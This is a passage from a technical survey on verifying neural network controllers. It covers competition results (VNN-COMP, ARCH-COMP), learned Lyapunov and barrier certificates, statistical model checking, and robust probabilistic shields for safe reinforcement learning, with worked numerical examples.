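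### What the VNN-COMP rankings measure

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed.

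SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, finished ninth, ahead of four other tools. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It ranked above them partly because it entered every benchmark, and the final score adds up all benchmark results with equal weight.

Seven of the 30 benchmarks, containing 488 of the problems, concern controllers or their certificates. The table shows four of these benchmarks, with a large image classifier for comparison.

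| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| LSNC-ReLU | drone controller with a Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Cersyve | certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| LinearizeNN | steering for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
| VGGNet-16 | image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

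The controllers are much smaller than the VGGNet-16 classifier, but size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel vary. ACAS Xu, the oldest of these benchmarks, consists of 45 networks with 300 units each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

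The steering network in LinearizeNN works from camera images. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs. The verifier varies these inputs, which are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera might record others.

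### Wrong answers

In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Mistakes are hard to detect because the correct answers to most of the problems are unknown. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. An incorrect proof goes undetected if no other tool finds a counterexample.

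Two benchmarks use problems whose answers the designers know in advance. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that common search methods are unlikely to find, so a tool that reports a proof almost certainly has a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, using a method much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-hard.

Rounding is one source of error. Many verification algorithms treat numbers as exact, while computers store them with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same network's terms in different orders can therefore disagree about an input close to the boundary.

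Earlier verifier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem being solved. One tool could prove the original specification while another returned an input that violated only the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the input region. If its output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds, so results in borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

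Some verifiers include safeguards against incorrect results. PyRAT's bounds account for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the outputs fall within the computed bounds, which can expose a bug but cannot rule one out.

Other errors are unrelated to rounding. A late bug in Agate produced invalid counterexamples and contributed to its last place. Its developer has since fixed the bug and extended the tests. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search for extreme outputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these results unsound. NNV, which came fifth, includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A "verified" verdict in the competition is therefore not always a proof, and an engineer who needs a proof has to check which method produced the verdict.

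### Controllers in a closed loop

VNN-COMP checks networks in isolation, while a separate event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers that run in a loop with a simulated machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which contain several problems. No controller has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

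| Tool | Problems listed | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23 problems on CORA's list, proving 14 and refuting 7. Eight of the 23 are versions of VCAS in which the tools fixed how the pilot responds to the advice, whereas the full requirement covers every response the pilot might choose.

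CartPole and a spacecraft docking task have not been verified over their full starting ranges. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, and each one can widen the computed set of possible states. CORA's proof covers a starting range cut to 40% in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking task, the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other craft. JuliaReach had to halve the range of starting velocities in both directions to prove that the craft obeys this limit.

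The choice of training method can make a controller much easier to verify. One benchmark contains two networks of the same size for steering a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, called robust here, was trained with an algorithm that updated the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach verified the robust network in 8 seconds and failed on the ordinary one.

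These results cover short runs, from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for the docking task. They are also all-or-nothing verdicts, so they do not test methods that bound the probability of failure.

Marzari and colleagues list the lack of standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open challenge, and ARCH-COMP only partly addresses it. Its organisers do not rank the tools, and they still distribute the specifications as plain text. The tools also do not always solve the same problem. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax refuted it because it assumes that the network acts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. For another benchmark, the control of a rotating body, the report lists immrax's result as a refutation in its table but describes it as a proof in the text.

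A high VNN-COMP score is therefore little evidence about whole runs, even though verifiers are also used to prove whole runs safe. CROWN-Reach extends the techniques of α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP, to closed loops. It split the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to verify five seconds of flight for a quadrotor whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 units. CORA, which placed sixth in VNN-COMP, verified the same flight in 33 seconds.

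## Computed proofs for neural controllers in continuous spaces

The ARCH-COMP tools can analyze a controller's behavior only for a limited time, because they enclose the possible states step by step and the enclosure tends to grow. A certificate function avoids this problem, because checking one step from every state proves a statement about runs of any length. In continuous spaces, people can rarely write such a function by hand, so researchers train a second neural network as the certificate and check it afterwards.

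### Training a certificate and correcting it

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, apply this idea to a spacecraft controller that they trained with deep reinforcement learning. The spacecraft has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, and its motion involves no chance. The certificate V must meet three conditions for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

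- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most β, it falls by at least ε in the next step.

As long as V has a lower bound, these conditions guarantee that the spacecraft reaches the goal safely. If V starts at 1, never goes below 0 and falls by 0.01 per step, the spacecraft arrives within 100 steps.

Most methods find V with a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier:

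1. The learner samples states, runs the controller for one step from each, and adjusts V to reduce a penalty for violated conditions. In some versions it also adjusts the controller.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its training data and starts again.
4. If the verifier proves that none exists, the loop ends and V is a valid certificate.

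For example, if V is 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in the next, the verifier returns the first state, and further training pushes the second value down relative to the first. As Abate explains, the learner needs only samples from the model, while the verifier uses the model's full equations. A badly trained V therefore slows the process but cannot produce a false proof.

The loop may never end because the controller is unsafe, the certificate network is too small, or the verifier is too slow. Some verifiers also return false counterexamples. For example, dReal, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers, can do this because it works with a small tolerance.

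Mandal and colleagues shorten the loop by fixing V at a low constant in the goal and a high constant in unsafe states. The network then has to learn only the values in between, and the condition on unsafe states holds automatically. For hard problems, they train a sequence of certificates separately and verify them jointly. One certificate might cover the approach from far away to an intermediate region, and another the rest of the way. With these techniques, they proved that the spacecraft reaches its destination and obeys a speed limit given by a nonlinear formula.

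Li and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen initial network and can produce a certificate that is slow to verify. Certified training instead puts the verifier's bounds into the training penalty. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

### From finitely many checks to every state

A verifier can evaluate V at only finitely many points, and V could violate a condition between them. There are two common ways to rule this out.

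One method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can change. Let F(x) be the next value of V minus its current value. This difference has to be negative. If F changes by at most L per metre, and every point of a cell lies within r metres of its centre, then F is negative throughout the cell whenever its value at the centre is below −L · r.

Suppose a controller halves a robot's distance x to its goal at every step, the robot starts at most 2 metres away, and the goal has a radius of 0.1 metres. With V = x², F is x²/4 − x² = −0.75x², and its slope never exceeds 3. At the edge of the goal, F is only −0.0075, so r must be below about 0.0026 metres, and a uniform grid needs about 360 cells.

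The other way is to bound V over a whole cell, using the bound propagation found in network verifiers. On a cell from a to b, the next value of V is at most b²/4 and the current value is at least a², so F is negative if b is less than 2a. Five cells are enough, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.19, 0.36, 0.69, 1.3 and 2 metres. A program can find such a division by splitting only the cells that fail.

The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten cells per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions and 10¹⁰ in ten. At a million cells per second, checking 10¹⁰ cells takes almost three hours. With 100 cells per axis, ten dimensions have 10²⁰ cells, which would take about three million years.

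The verifier also needs a region to check, and programs such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes. A box usually has corners from which no controller can recover. Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker condition, that for each state in the box, either V is at least a level ρ, or V falls and the next state is still inside the box. The proof then covers only the starting states where V is below ρ. Lowering ρ makes the proof easier but leaves a smaller set of starting states covered.

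### Certificates for systems with noise

In stochastic systems, V must be at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of success. This minimum is 20 for p = 95% and one million for p = 99.9999%.

Such large values of V are a problem for methods that use a Lipschitz constant. If an unsafe state lies one metre from a starting state, V has to rise by almost a million within that metre. Near the start, V is about 1 and can fall by at most 1 per step, so a grid based on a single Lipschitz constant would need cells about a millionth of a metre wide.

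In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) build on the reach-avoid certificates of Žikelić and colleagues, but work with the logarithm of V. The logarithm of a million is only 13.8, so the slope can be tens of thousands of times smaller. They still check the certificate by dividing the space into cells and using Lipschitz constants. The smaller slope permits larger cells, but their number still grows exponentially with dimension.

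Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use bounds on cells instead, for systems whose state changes continuously under random noise. Engineers describe such systems by stochastic differential equations, which specify a drift (the average direction of motion) and the strength of the noise. In one dimension, the average rate of change of V is

slope of V × drift + ½ × curvature of V × (noise strength)².

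With V = x², drift −x and noise strength 0.5x, the expected rate of change of V is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², so V falls on average. The certificate network has to be smooth because of the curvature term, which rules out ReLU networks, since their slope jumps at the kinks.

Their method, Hard-SAT, combines the learner and the verifier. For each cell, it computes the worst possible violation of each condition, and it uses the sum of these violations as the training penalty. When the penalty reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and no separate check is needed. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

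The table compares Hard-SAT with an earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains V and then checks it. The task is to prove a success probability of at least 95%. The scaling test uses a system with linear drift and noise that depends on the state, because the number of variables can grow without changing the system's structure.

| System | Variables | Earlier method | Hard-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
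| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s; 49,306 cells | 423 s; 9,227 cells |
| Scaling test | 2 | 54 s; 92,911 cells | 14 s; 607 cells |
| Scaling test | 3 | out of memory at 434,186 cells | 11 min; 7,319 cells |
| Scaling test | 4 | not attempted | 71 min; 61,228 cells |
| Scaling test | 5 | not attempted | 32 h; 342,208 cells |

Hard-SAT needs far fewer cells, although it was slower on the pendulum. Its 342,208 cells in five dimensions correspond to only about 13 per axis, which leaves little room to reduce the number further. Adding the fifth variable multiplied the running time by 27. If a sixth did the same, the run would take about five weeks.

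The five-dimensional result also does not concern a machine. When Kong and colleagues trained a neural controller together with its certificate, the largest systems had three variables. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. This model took 23 hours and 167,411 cells. The proof guarantees success with probability at least 95%, while the controller succeeded in every simulated run.

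To handle more dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with sampled states. This version handled ten dimensions in about 94 seconds, but the conditions could still fail in a small part of the space.

### Larger networks and more variables without noise

When a system has no noise, the verifier does not have to deal with averages or curvature. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check neural barrier functions for systems with two to four variables. The verifier must show that in every state where the barrier function h is at least zero, some available control input keeps h from falling too fast.

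This condition involves the slope of the network, so Vertovec and colleagues extend bound propagation to slopes. They divide the space into triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, because the condition mixes several variables and splitting a box along one axis often doesn't help much.

They verified all six test networks on an ordinary graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Five networks took between 1.7 and 145 seconds each. The sixth took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions, despite having only two layers of 64 units. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, required only 9,142 regions. The solver dReal was run on four of the six networks. It took more than 300 times as long on two and ran out of time on the other two.

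These proofs show that a safe input exists in every state of the region, but not that a trained policy chooses one. An engineer could use the barrier function to correct the policy's actions, as a shield does, or check the same condition with the policy's own action in place of the best one.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, handle a system with ten variables by proving a different property. Their controller flies a model of a quadrotor described by its position, velocity, thrust and three angles. They prove that the region is contracting, which means that the distance between any two runs shrinks as long as both stay well inside it. The rate is 0.1 per unit of time, so the distance halves about every seven units. A second network defines how to measure this distance in each state.

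Contraction helps the quadrotor follow a planned path. The quadrotor applies the input π(x) − π(x′) + u′, where π is the trained controller, x′ the planned state and u′ the planned input. Its distance from the path then shrinks at the proven rate if a tube around the path stays inside the region.

The controller and the distance network each have two hidden layers of 32 units, and training them together with the proof took 644 seconds. The region covers positions up to 10 metres from its centre along each axis, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided only the roll and pitch axes, into ten parts each, which gives 100 cells instead of 10¹⁰. So few cells were probably enough because the model's laws of motion are nonlinear only in thrust, roll and pitch.

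For each cell, bound propagation encloses the 100 entries of a 10-by-10 matrix in intervals, and contraction follows if every matrix within these intervals passes a test. Checking every combination of interval endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests (more than 10³⁰), but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ (1,024).

The other step is to write the formula in a form that suits interval arithmetic. Suppose a lies between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and d between −1 and 1. The expressions 2a(b + a(d + 0.5)) and 2a²d + 2ab + a² are equal, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The second bound is looser because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a as an independent number, and a occurs more often in the second expression. If the proof requires a value of at most 0, only the first form succeeds.

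However, the proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in the region, and in some simulated runs it left before the controller brought it back. The method also does not limit the control inputs. Harapanahalli and colleagues list both gaps as future work. The result guarantees accurate tracking only under conditions that an engineer still has to establish, and it does not cover obstacle avoidance unless the planned path accounts for obstacles.

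### Controllers for computer networks

Some controllers have more inputs than any of these machines but make decisions that are easier to analyse. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool for verifying neural controllers in computer systems. One example in the paper, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its network has 30 inputs, which are three statistics about delays and lost data for each of the last ten decisions, and one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units.

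The tool alternates between two kinds of search. Bounded model checking chains k copies of the network together and looks for a failure within k steps of a starting state, but it cannot rule out failures in longer runs. The other search, k-induction, looks for k consecutive undesirable steps beginning in any state. If none exist, at least one of every k consecutive steps is good, however long the run lasts. If the search finds such a sequence, the sequence may begin in a state that the system never reaches, so the tool increases k and tries again.

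Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora always eventually speeds up when network conditions remain excellent. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. They also proved that it eventually slows down when conditions remain poor, which needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours of computation. The overlap between consecutive inputs helps. Because each input repeats nine of the ten previous measurements, only 42 of the 150 numbers in five inputs can vary independently.

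Aurora does not meet every requirement, since it sometimes slows down slightly even when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues used a binary search to find how large this slowdown can be. At each step, the verifier checks whether a slowdown of a given size is possible, and the tool halves the remaining range based on the result. Amir and colleagues call the resulting limit an invariant, although it applies to a single decision rather than to the set of states that a run can reach.

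A similar search showed that several copies of Aurora behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs, even though they had earned about the same reward in training. When conditions were poor, some copies slowed down depending on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and others depending on the measurements' absolute values.

### Joining separately trained controllers

Verifying one controller for a long mission can be much harder than verifying separate controllers for its parts. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) start with a set of neural controllers, each trained to steer toward a particular region. Their method searches for an order in which these controllers complete a mission specified in temporal logic.

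In one example, a drone has to deliver a package at location B and then another at A, without flying over any of three buildings. The program translates this mission into an automaton that records which deliveries the drone has made. Each path through the automaton is a sequence of tasks, such as "reach B while avoiding A and the buildings".

For each task, the program encloses all states that the drone could reach at each time step under the chosen controller. The task succeeds if one of these enclosures lies entirely inside B and no earlier one touches a forbidden area. That enclosure then becomes the set of starting states for the next controller. Two controllers that each work alone may still fail together, for example if the first delivers the package but leaves the drone in a position from which the second cannot avoid a building. If that happens, the program tries another path through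 the automaton.

If the search succeeds, the mission succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the starting set, under the method's assumptions. The same controllers can serve new missions without further training. The search can fail even when a suitable order exists. The method covers only missions that end, so it could not handle a requirement to keep visiting two offices forever.

### How the sizes compare

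The table lists the largest results next to two common tasks for deep reinforcement learning.

| Task | State variables or inputs | Proven property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt-rotor aircraft with noise (Kong and colleagues) | 3 | reaches forward flight safely in at least 95% of runs | 23 h |
| Scaling test with noise (Kong and colleagues) | 5 | reaches its goal safely in at least 95% of runs | 32 h |
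| Hardest barrier function (Vertovec and colleagues) | at most 4 | a safe input always exists | 36 min |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | runs approach each other within a region | 11 min |
| Aurora (Amir and colleagues) | 30 | eventually slows down in poor conditions | 4.5 h |
| Simulated humanoid in OpenAI Gym | 376 | none | – |
| Atari game played from four 84 × 84 images | 28,224 | none | – |

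The networks differ in size as well. The largest one that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000 weights, while a standard network for Atari games has about 1.7 million. For methods that divide the space into cells, the number of inputs matters more than the size of the network. Even with two cells per axis, a humanoid with 376 variables would require 2³⁷⁶ cells, or about 10¹¹³.

The larger entries in the table avoid this growth because their problems have special structure. The quadrotor needed cells along only two of its ten axes, and Aurora has a small network whose inputs overlap from one decision to the next. Neither result is evidence that an arbitrary controller with ten or thirty inputs can be verified.

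### Exact models and bounded errors

Most of these proofs assume that the equations of motion are exactly right. Mandal et al. and Harapanahalli et al. verify their controllers against fixed equations. Vertovec et al. bound the error from replacing the equations with simpler linear ones, but not the difference between the equations and a real machine. Kong et al. include noise but assume that its strength and the drift are known, so their 95% guarantee covers random gusts of the assumed strength but not a steady wind that the model leaves out.

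A verifier can also allow for a bounded error in the model. Suppose the robot that halves its distance to the goal can end each step up to 0.05 metres from the predicted position. Its next distance is at most x/2 + 0.05, which is less than x whenever x is above 0.1. The same V therefore proves that the robot keeps approaching until it reaches the edge of its goal. If the error can be 0.1 metres, V is guaranteed to decrease only when the robot is more than 0.2 metres from the goal, so the engineer has to accept a goal region twice as wide.

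Li and colleagues give a general version of this check that treats the disturbance as an additional input to the verifier. The proof then covers every disturbance within the stated limits, including one that always pushes in the worst direction. But each component of the disturbance adds a dimension, so verifying a machine with six state variables and three components of wind is a nine-dimensional problem.

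The proofs about Aurora depend less on a model of the environment. Amir and colleagues let the next measurements take any value that fits the conditions under study, so the results do not rely on a prediction of internet traffic. They can do this because the requirements concern how Aurora responds to its measurements. Proving a requirement about the delays users experience would take a model of how the network responds to Aurora.

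Wang and colleagues also compute their enclosures without the equations of motion, using simulated runs and an assumed upper limit on outside disturbances such as gusts of wind. Their guarantee of success with probability 1 therefore applies to a real drone only if the simulator is accurate enough and no disturbance exceeds that limit.

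## Guarantees estimated from samples

An engineer who has no reliable equations for a machine can still run it, or a simulator of it, and count how often it fails. The engineer can then use statistics to turn these counts into a statement like "at most 2% of runs end in a crash, with 95% confidence". Researchers call this a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee.

### Counting failures in whole runs

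Statistical model checking estimates a probability from independent random runs. A program starts the system, lets the policy act until the run ends, records whether the run met the requirement, and repeats. A formula that Okamoto published in 1959 gives a sufficient number of runs. To land within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, the program needs

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of states. The program evaluates the network once per step and stores no list of states.

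*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which applies statistical model checking to trained policies. The method's developers tested it on a simplified Racetrack, a driving game in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The method can treat the network as a black box, but it needs an executable model of the environment.

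Whole runs also reveal errors that a state-by-state comparison hides, such as a single wrong action on the route of Gross's taxi. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) therefore recommends using whole runs to test a network that imitates an expert.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools give wrong answers more often than their stated error rates allow. The usual cause is the textbook confidence interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the observed share of failures and k is the number of runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, this interval has zero width and puts the risk at exactly zero. A policy that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so for this policy the "95%" interval is wrong in at least 37% of 1,000-run tests.

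Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead. Its upper end is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures is δ/2, and its lower end is the one at which the chance of seeing at least that number is δ/2. If k runs contain no failure, the upper end u solves (1 − u)ᵏ = δ/2. For 18,445 runs without a failure, u is 0.02%, while Okamoto's formula gives an upper bound of 1%.

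A confidence interval also loses its guaranteed 95% coverage if the tester recomputes it after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, because the width depends on the failures seen so far. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by using part of the error allowance for a rough first estimate that determines the size of a second batch.

### Rare failures and changed conditions

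An error of 0.01 is far too large for estimating a risk of one in a million. Lowering the Clopper-Pearson bound to one in a million takes about 3.7 million runs without a failure. If each delivery takes a real robot five minutes, 18,445 deliveries take 64 days of non-stop driving, and 3.7 million take 35 years.

Gross's bridge policy exhausts its budget about once in 850,000 runs. A batch of 18,445 simulated runs would contain no such event about 98% of the time, and estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value would take roughly 330 million runs.

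The estimate also describes only the conditions that produced the sample, so more runs in an inaccurate simulator narrow the interval around a wrong value. Like a model checker's result, it no longer applies once the policy is trained further. An engineer who tests 100 saved versions of a network and keeps the best needs a confidence statement that covers all 100 tests, which raises the number of runs per version from 18,445 to about 41,500.

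### Intervals for every transition

A shield's guarantee can be based on estimates of the environment. Counting one policy's failures is not enough, because the shield also has to cover policies that don't exist yet. For each state and action, a program samples the next state many times and computes an interval for the probability of each outcome. The result is a robust MDP like Bacci and Parker's, but with intervals estimated from data. A model checker can then compute the highest risk possible for probabilities within those intervals.

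Each interval may be wrong, and the chances of error add up. In a model with 50 uncertain transitions, an overall confidence of 95% allows each interval a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Suppose a program samples an action 1,000 times and never sees a failure. If the Clopper-Pearson upper bound u may be wrong with probability 0.0005, it solves (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0005, so u is about 0.76%. Over 100 such steps, this bound allows a failure risk of about 53%. With 20,000 clean samples, the bound falls to 0.038% per step and 3.7% over 100 steps.

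Observing 1,000 runs of 100 steps each without a failure would bound the risk of failure per run at 0.76%. But that test uses a hundred times as many steps, and its result applies only to the policy used in those runs.

Sampling also leaves open the possibility of transitions that have not been seen. No number of samples can prove that a jump from a safe state to a crash is impossible, so the upper bound on its probability always stays above zero. Ruling it out requires either knowing in advance which transitions are possible or assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If this minimum is 5% and the two outcomes seen so far have lower bounds of 60% and 36%, at most 4% remains, which is too little for a third outcome.

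### A shield built on the intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) turns such a model into a shield. It reuses the risk budgets of the 2025 shield, in which the agent reserves part of its allowed risk for each possible next state. The average budget over the next states must now stay within the current budget for every choice of probabilities inside the intervals.

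Suppose the delivery robot's engineer samples 1,000 fast steps in the doorway and sees 20 crashes. The interval for the crash probability runs from about 0.8% to 3.9%. With a safety threshold of 3%, no shield exists, because the worst case exceeds the threshold. After 20,000 samples with 400 crashes, the upper end is about 2.35%, so a shield exists and lets the agent take some risk.

With probability at least 95%, every true transition probability lies inside its interval. If so, the real environment is one of those that the shield allows for, and every policy that obeys the shield meets the threshold. The 95% confidence depends only on the intervals, so one set of samples covers all these policies at once, including every partly trained network produced during training.

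Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe in the learned model, so as the intervals shrink, the best reward under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy in the real environment.

They tested the method on a media-streaming task, a grid world called Colour Bomb and Pacman, each in two variants, and trained the agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and compared four shields:

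- one with the true probabilities,
- one that takes the observed frequencies as exact,
- a robust shield that knows which transitions exist,
- a robust shield that knows only the minimum transition probability.

Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples they earned less reward, and in the slippery version of Pacman the smallest samples produced no shield. With many samples they earned nearly as much reward as the shield that had the true probabilities.

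The shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently violated the safety threshold. This can happen in the doorway example, where ten samples of a slow step contain no crash 90% of the time. If the shield then estimates the risk as zero, it allows the robot to take slow steps indefinitely, and the robot crashes in 5% of runs.

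The evaluation was small, with 15 episodes per measurement and three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the risk could still be almost 8% at 95% confidence. The tests can expose a badly unsafe shield, but the evidence that robust shields keep to a threshold comes from the theorem. The samples also came from a simulator that can start in any state, which a physical robot cannot do.

### Learning during training or from an old log

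*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does not use that simulator. The agent always starts in the initial state, and the data come from its own training. The engineer knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. By default, the program updates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

This creates a conflict between safety and learning. At first every interval is wide, so a cautious shield blocks actions that are merely unfamiliar, and the agent never gathers the data that would show they are safe. The agent therefore takes a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it.

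The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action passes, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. It ignores risk the agent has already taken. The default method for computing intervals also has no PAC guarantee, because the version with one needed more data and sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful.

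The tests used five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In three of them, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft, an ant must get around a predator, and an agent must avoid sinkholes. In "crossroads" the agent picks one of two long roads, and in "gravity" it visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The table shows the probability that the final policy fails, averaged over 100 runs, for different lookaheads. PRISM computed the probability for each run from the true model, so there is no sampling error within a run.

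| Lookahead (steps) | Aircraft | Ant | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

At crossroads, a 75-step lookahead completely misses the risk of taking the more rewarding road. In the gravity task, a longer lookahead improves safety but cuts the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

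The aircraft stays above 8% at every lookahead, although the shield's setting is 5%. Early in training the agent finds a mediocre route and flies it often. The intervals along this route narrow, so it looks safer than alternatives the agent has hardly tried, and the shield keeps the agent on it. Pessimism about unknown actions can thus lead to a less safe policy.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that cannot explore. It must improve on an older policy before deployment, using only a fixed log of that policy's behaviour. Their program computes intervals from the log, excludes actions whose worst-case risk is too high, and optimises over the rest. Where the log contains little data, the program uses the old policy with the excluded actions removed.

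They use Hoeffding's inequality for the intervals because it is simple, but it is loose when failures are rare. For 1,000 samples without a failure and an allowed error probability of 0.001, it gives an upper bound of about 6.2%, about eight times the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Their guarantee holds with 90% confidence and applies to single actions. After each allowed action, some continuation keeps the risk below the threshold. As with the delta-shield, the agent need not follow that continuation, so the total risk can exceed the threshold. Of these three shields, only the one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bounds the risk of the whole run.

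Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a Pacman maze with 118,000 states. The shield helped most when the log was short. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded results beat the average unshielded result at every log size. The researchers inferred safety from the reward, which is negative only in unsafe states. A policy with a negative average reward must sometimes fail, but one with a positive average may still exceed the risk threshold. Like the adaptive shield, this one worked with policies stored as tables, so neither study tested a neural network.

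### Latent models with a measured error

All three shields need a finite list of states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn such a list for environments with continuous states. They record a trained policy as it runs and use the recordings to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short code and reconstructs the state from that code. The codes are the states of a small "latent" MDP. The same training produces a simplified copy of the policy that works on the codes, and a model checker can analyse this copy in the latent MDP.

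The result is worth little unless the latent MDP resembles the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues measure the difference with a transition loss L. For each state that the policy visits, they compare the true distribution of the next code with the predicted one, and they average the distance. For the discounted probability of reaching a given set of states, the average error of the latent model is then at most

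γL / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the computed probability may be off by about 10 percentage points on average. With L = 0.01, the bound is 99 points and says nothing.

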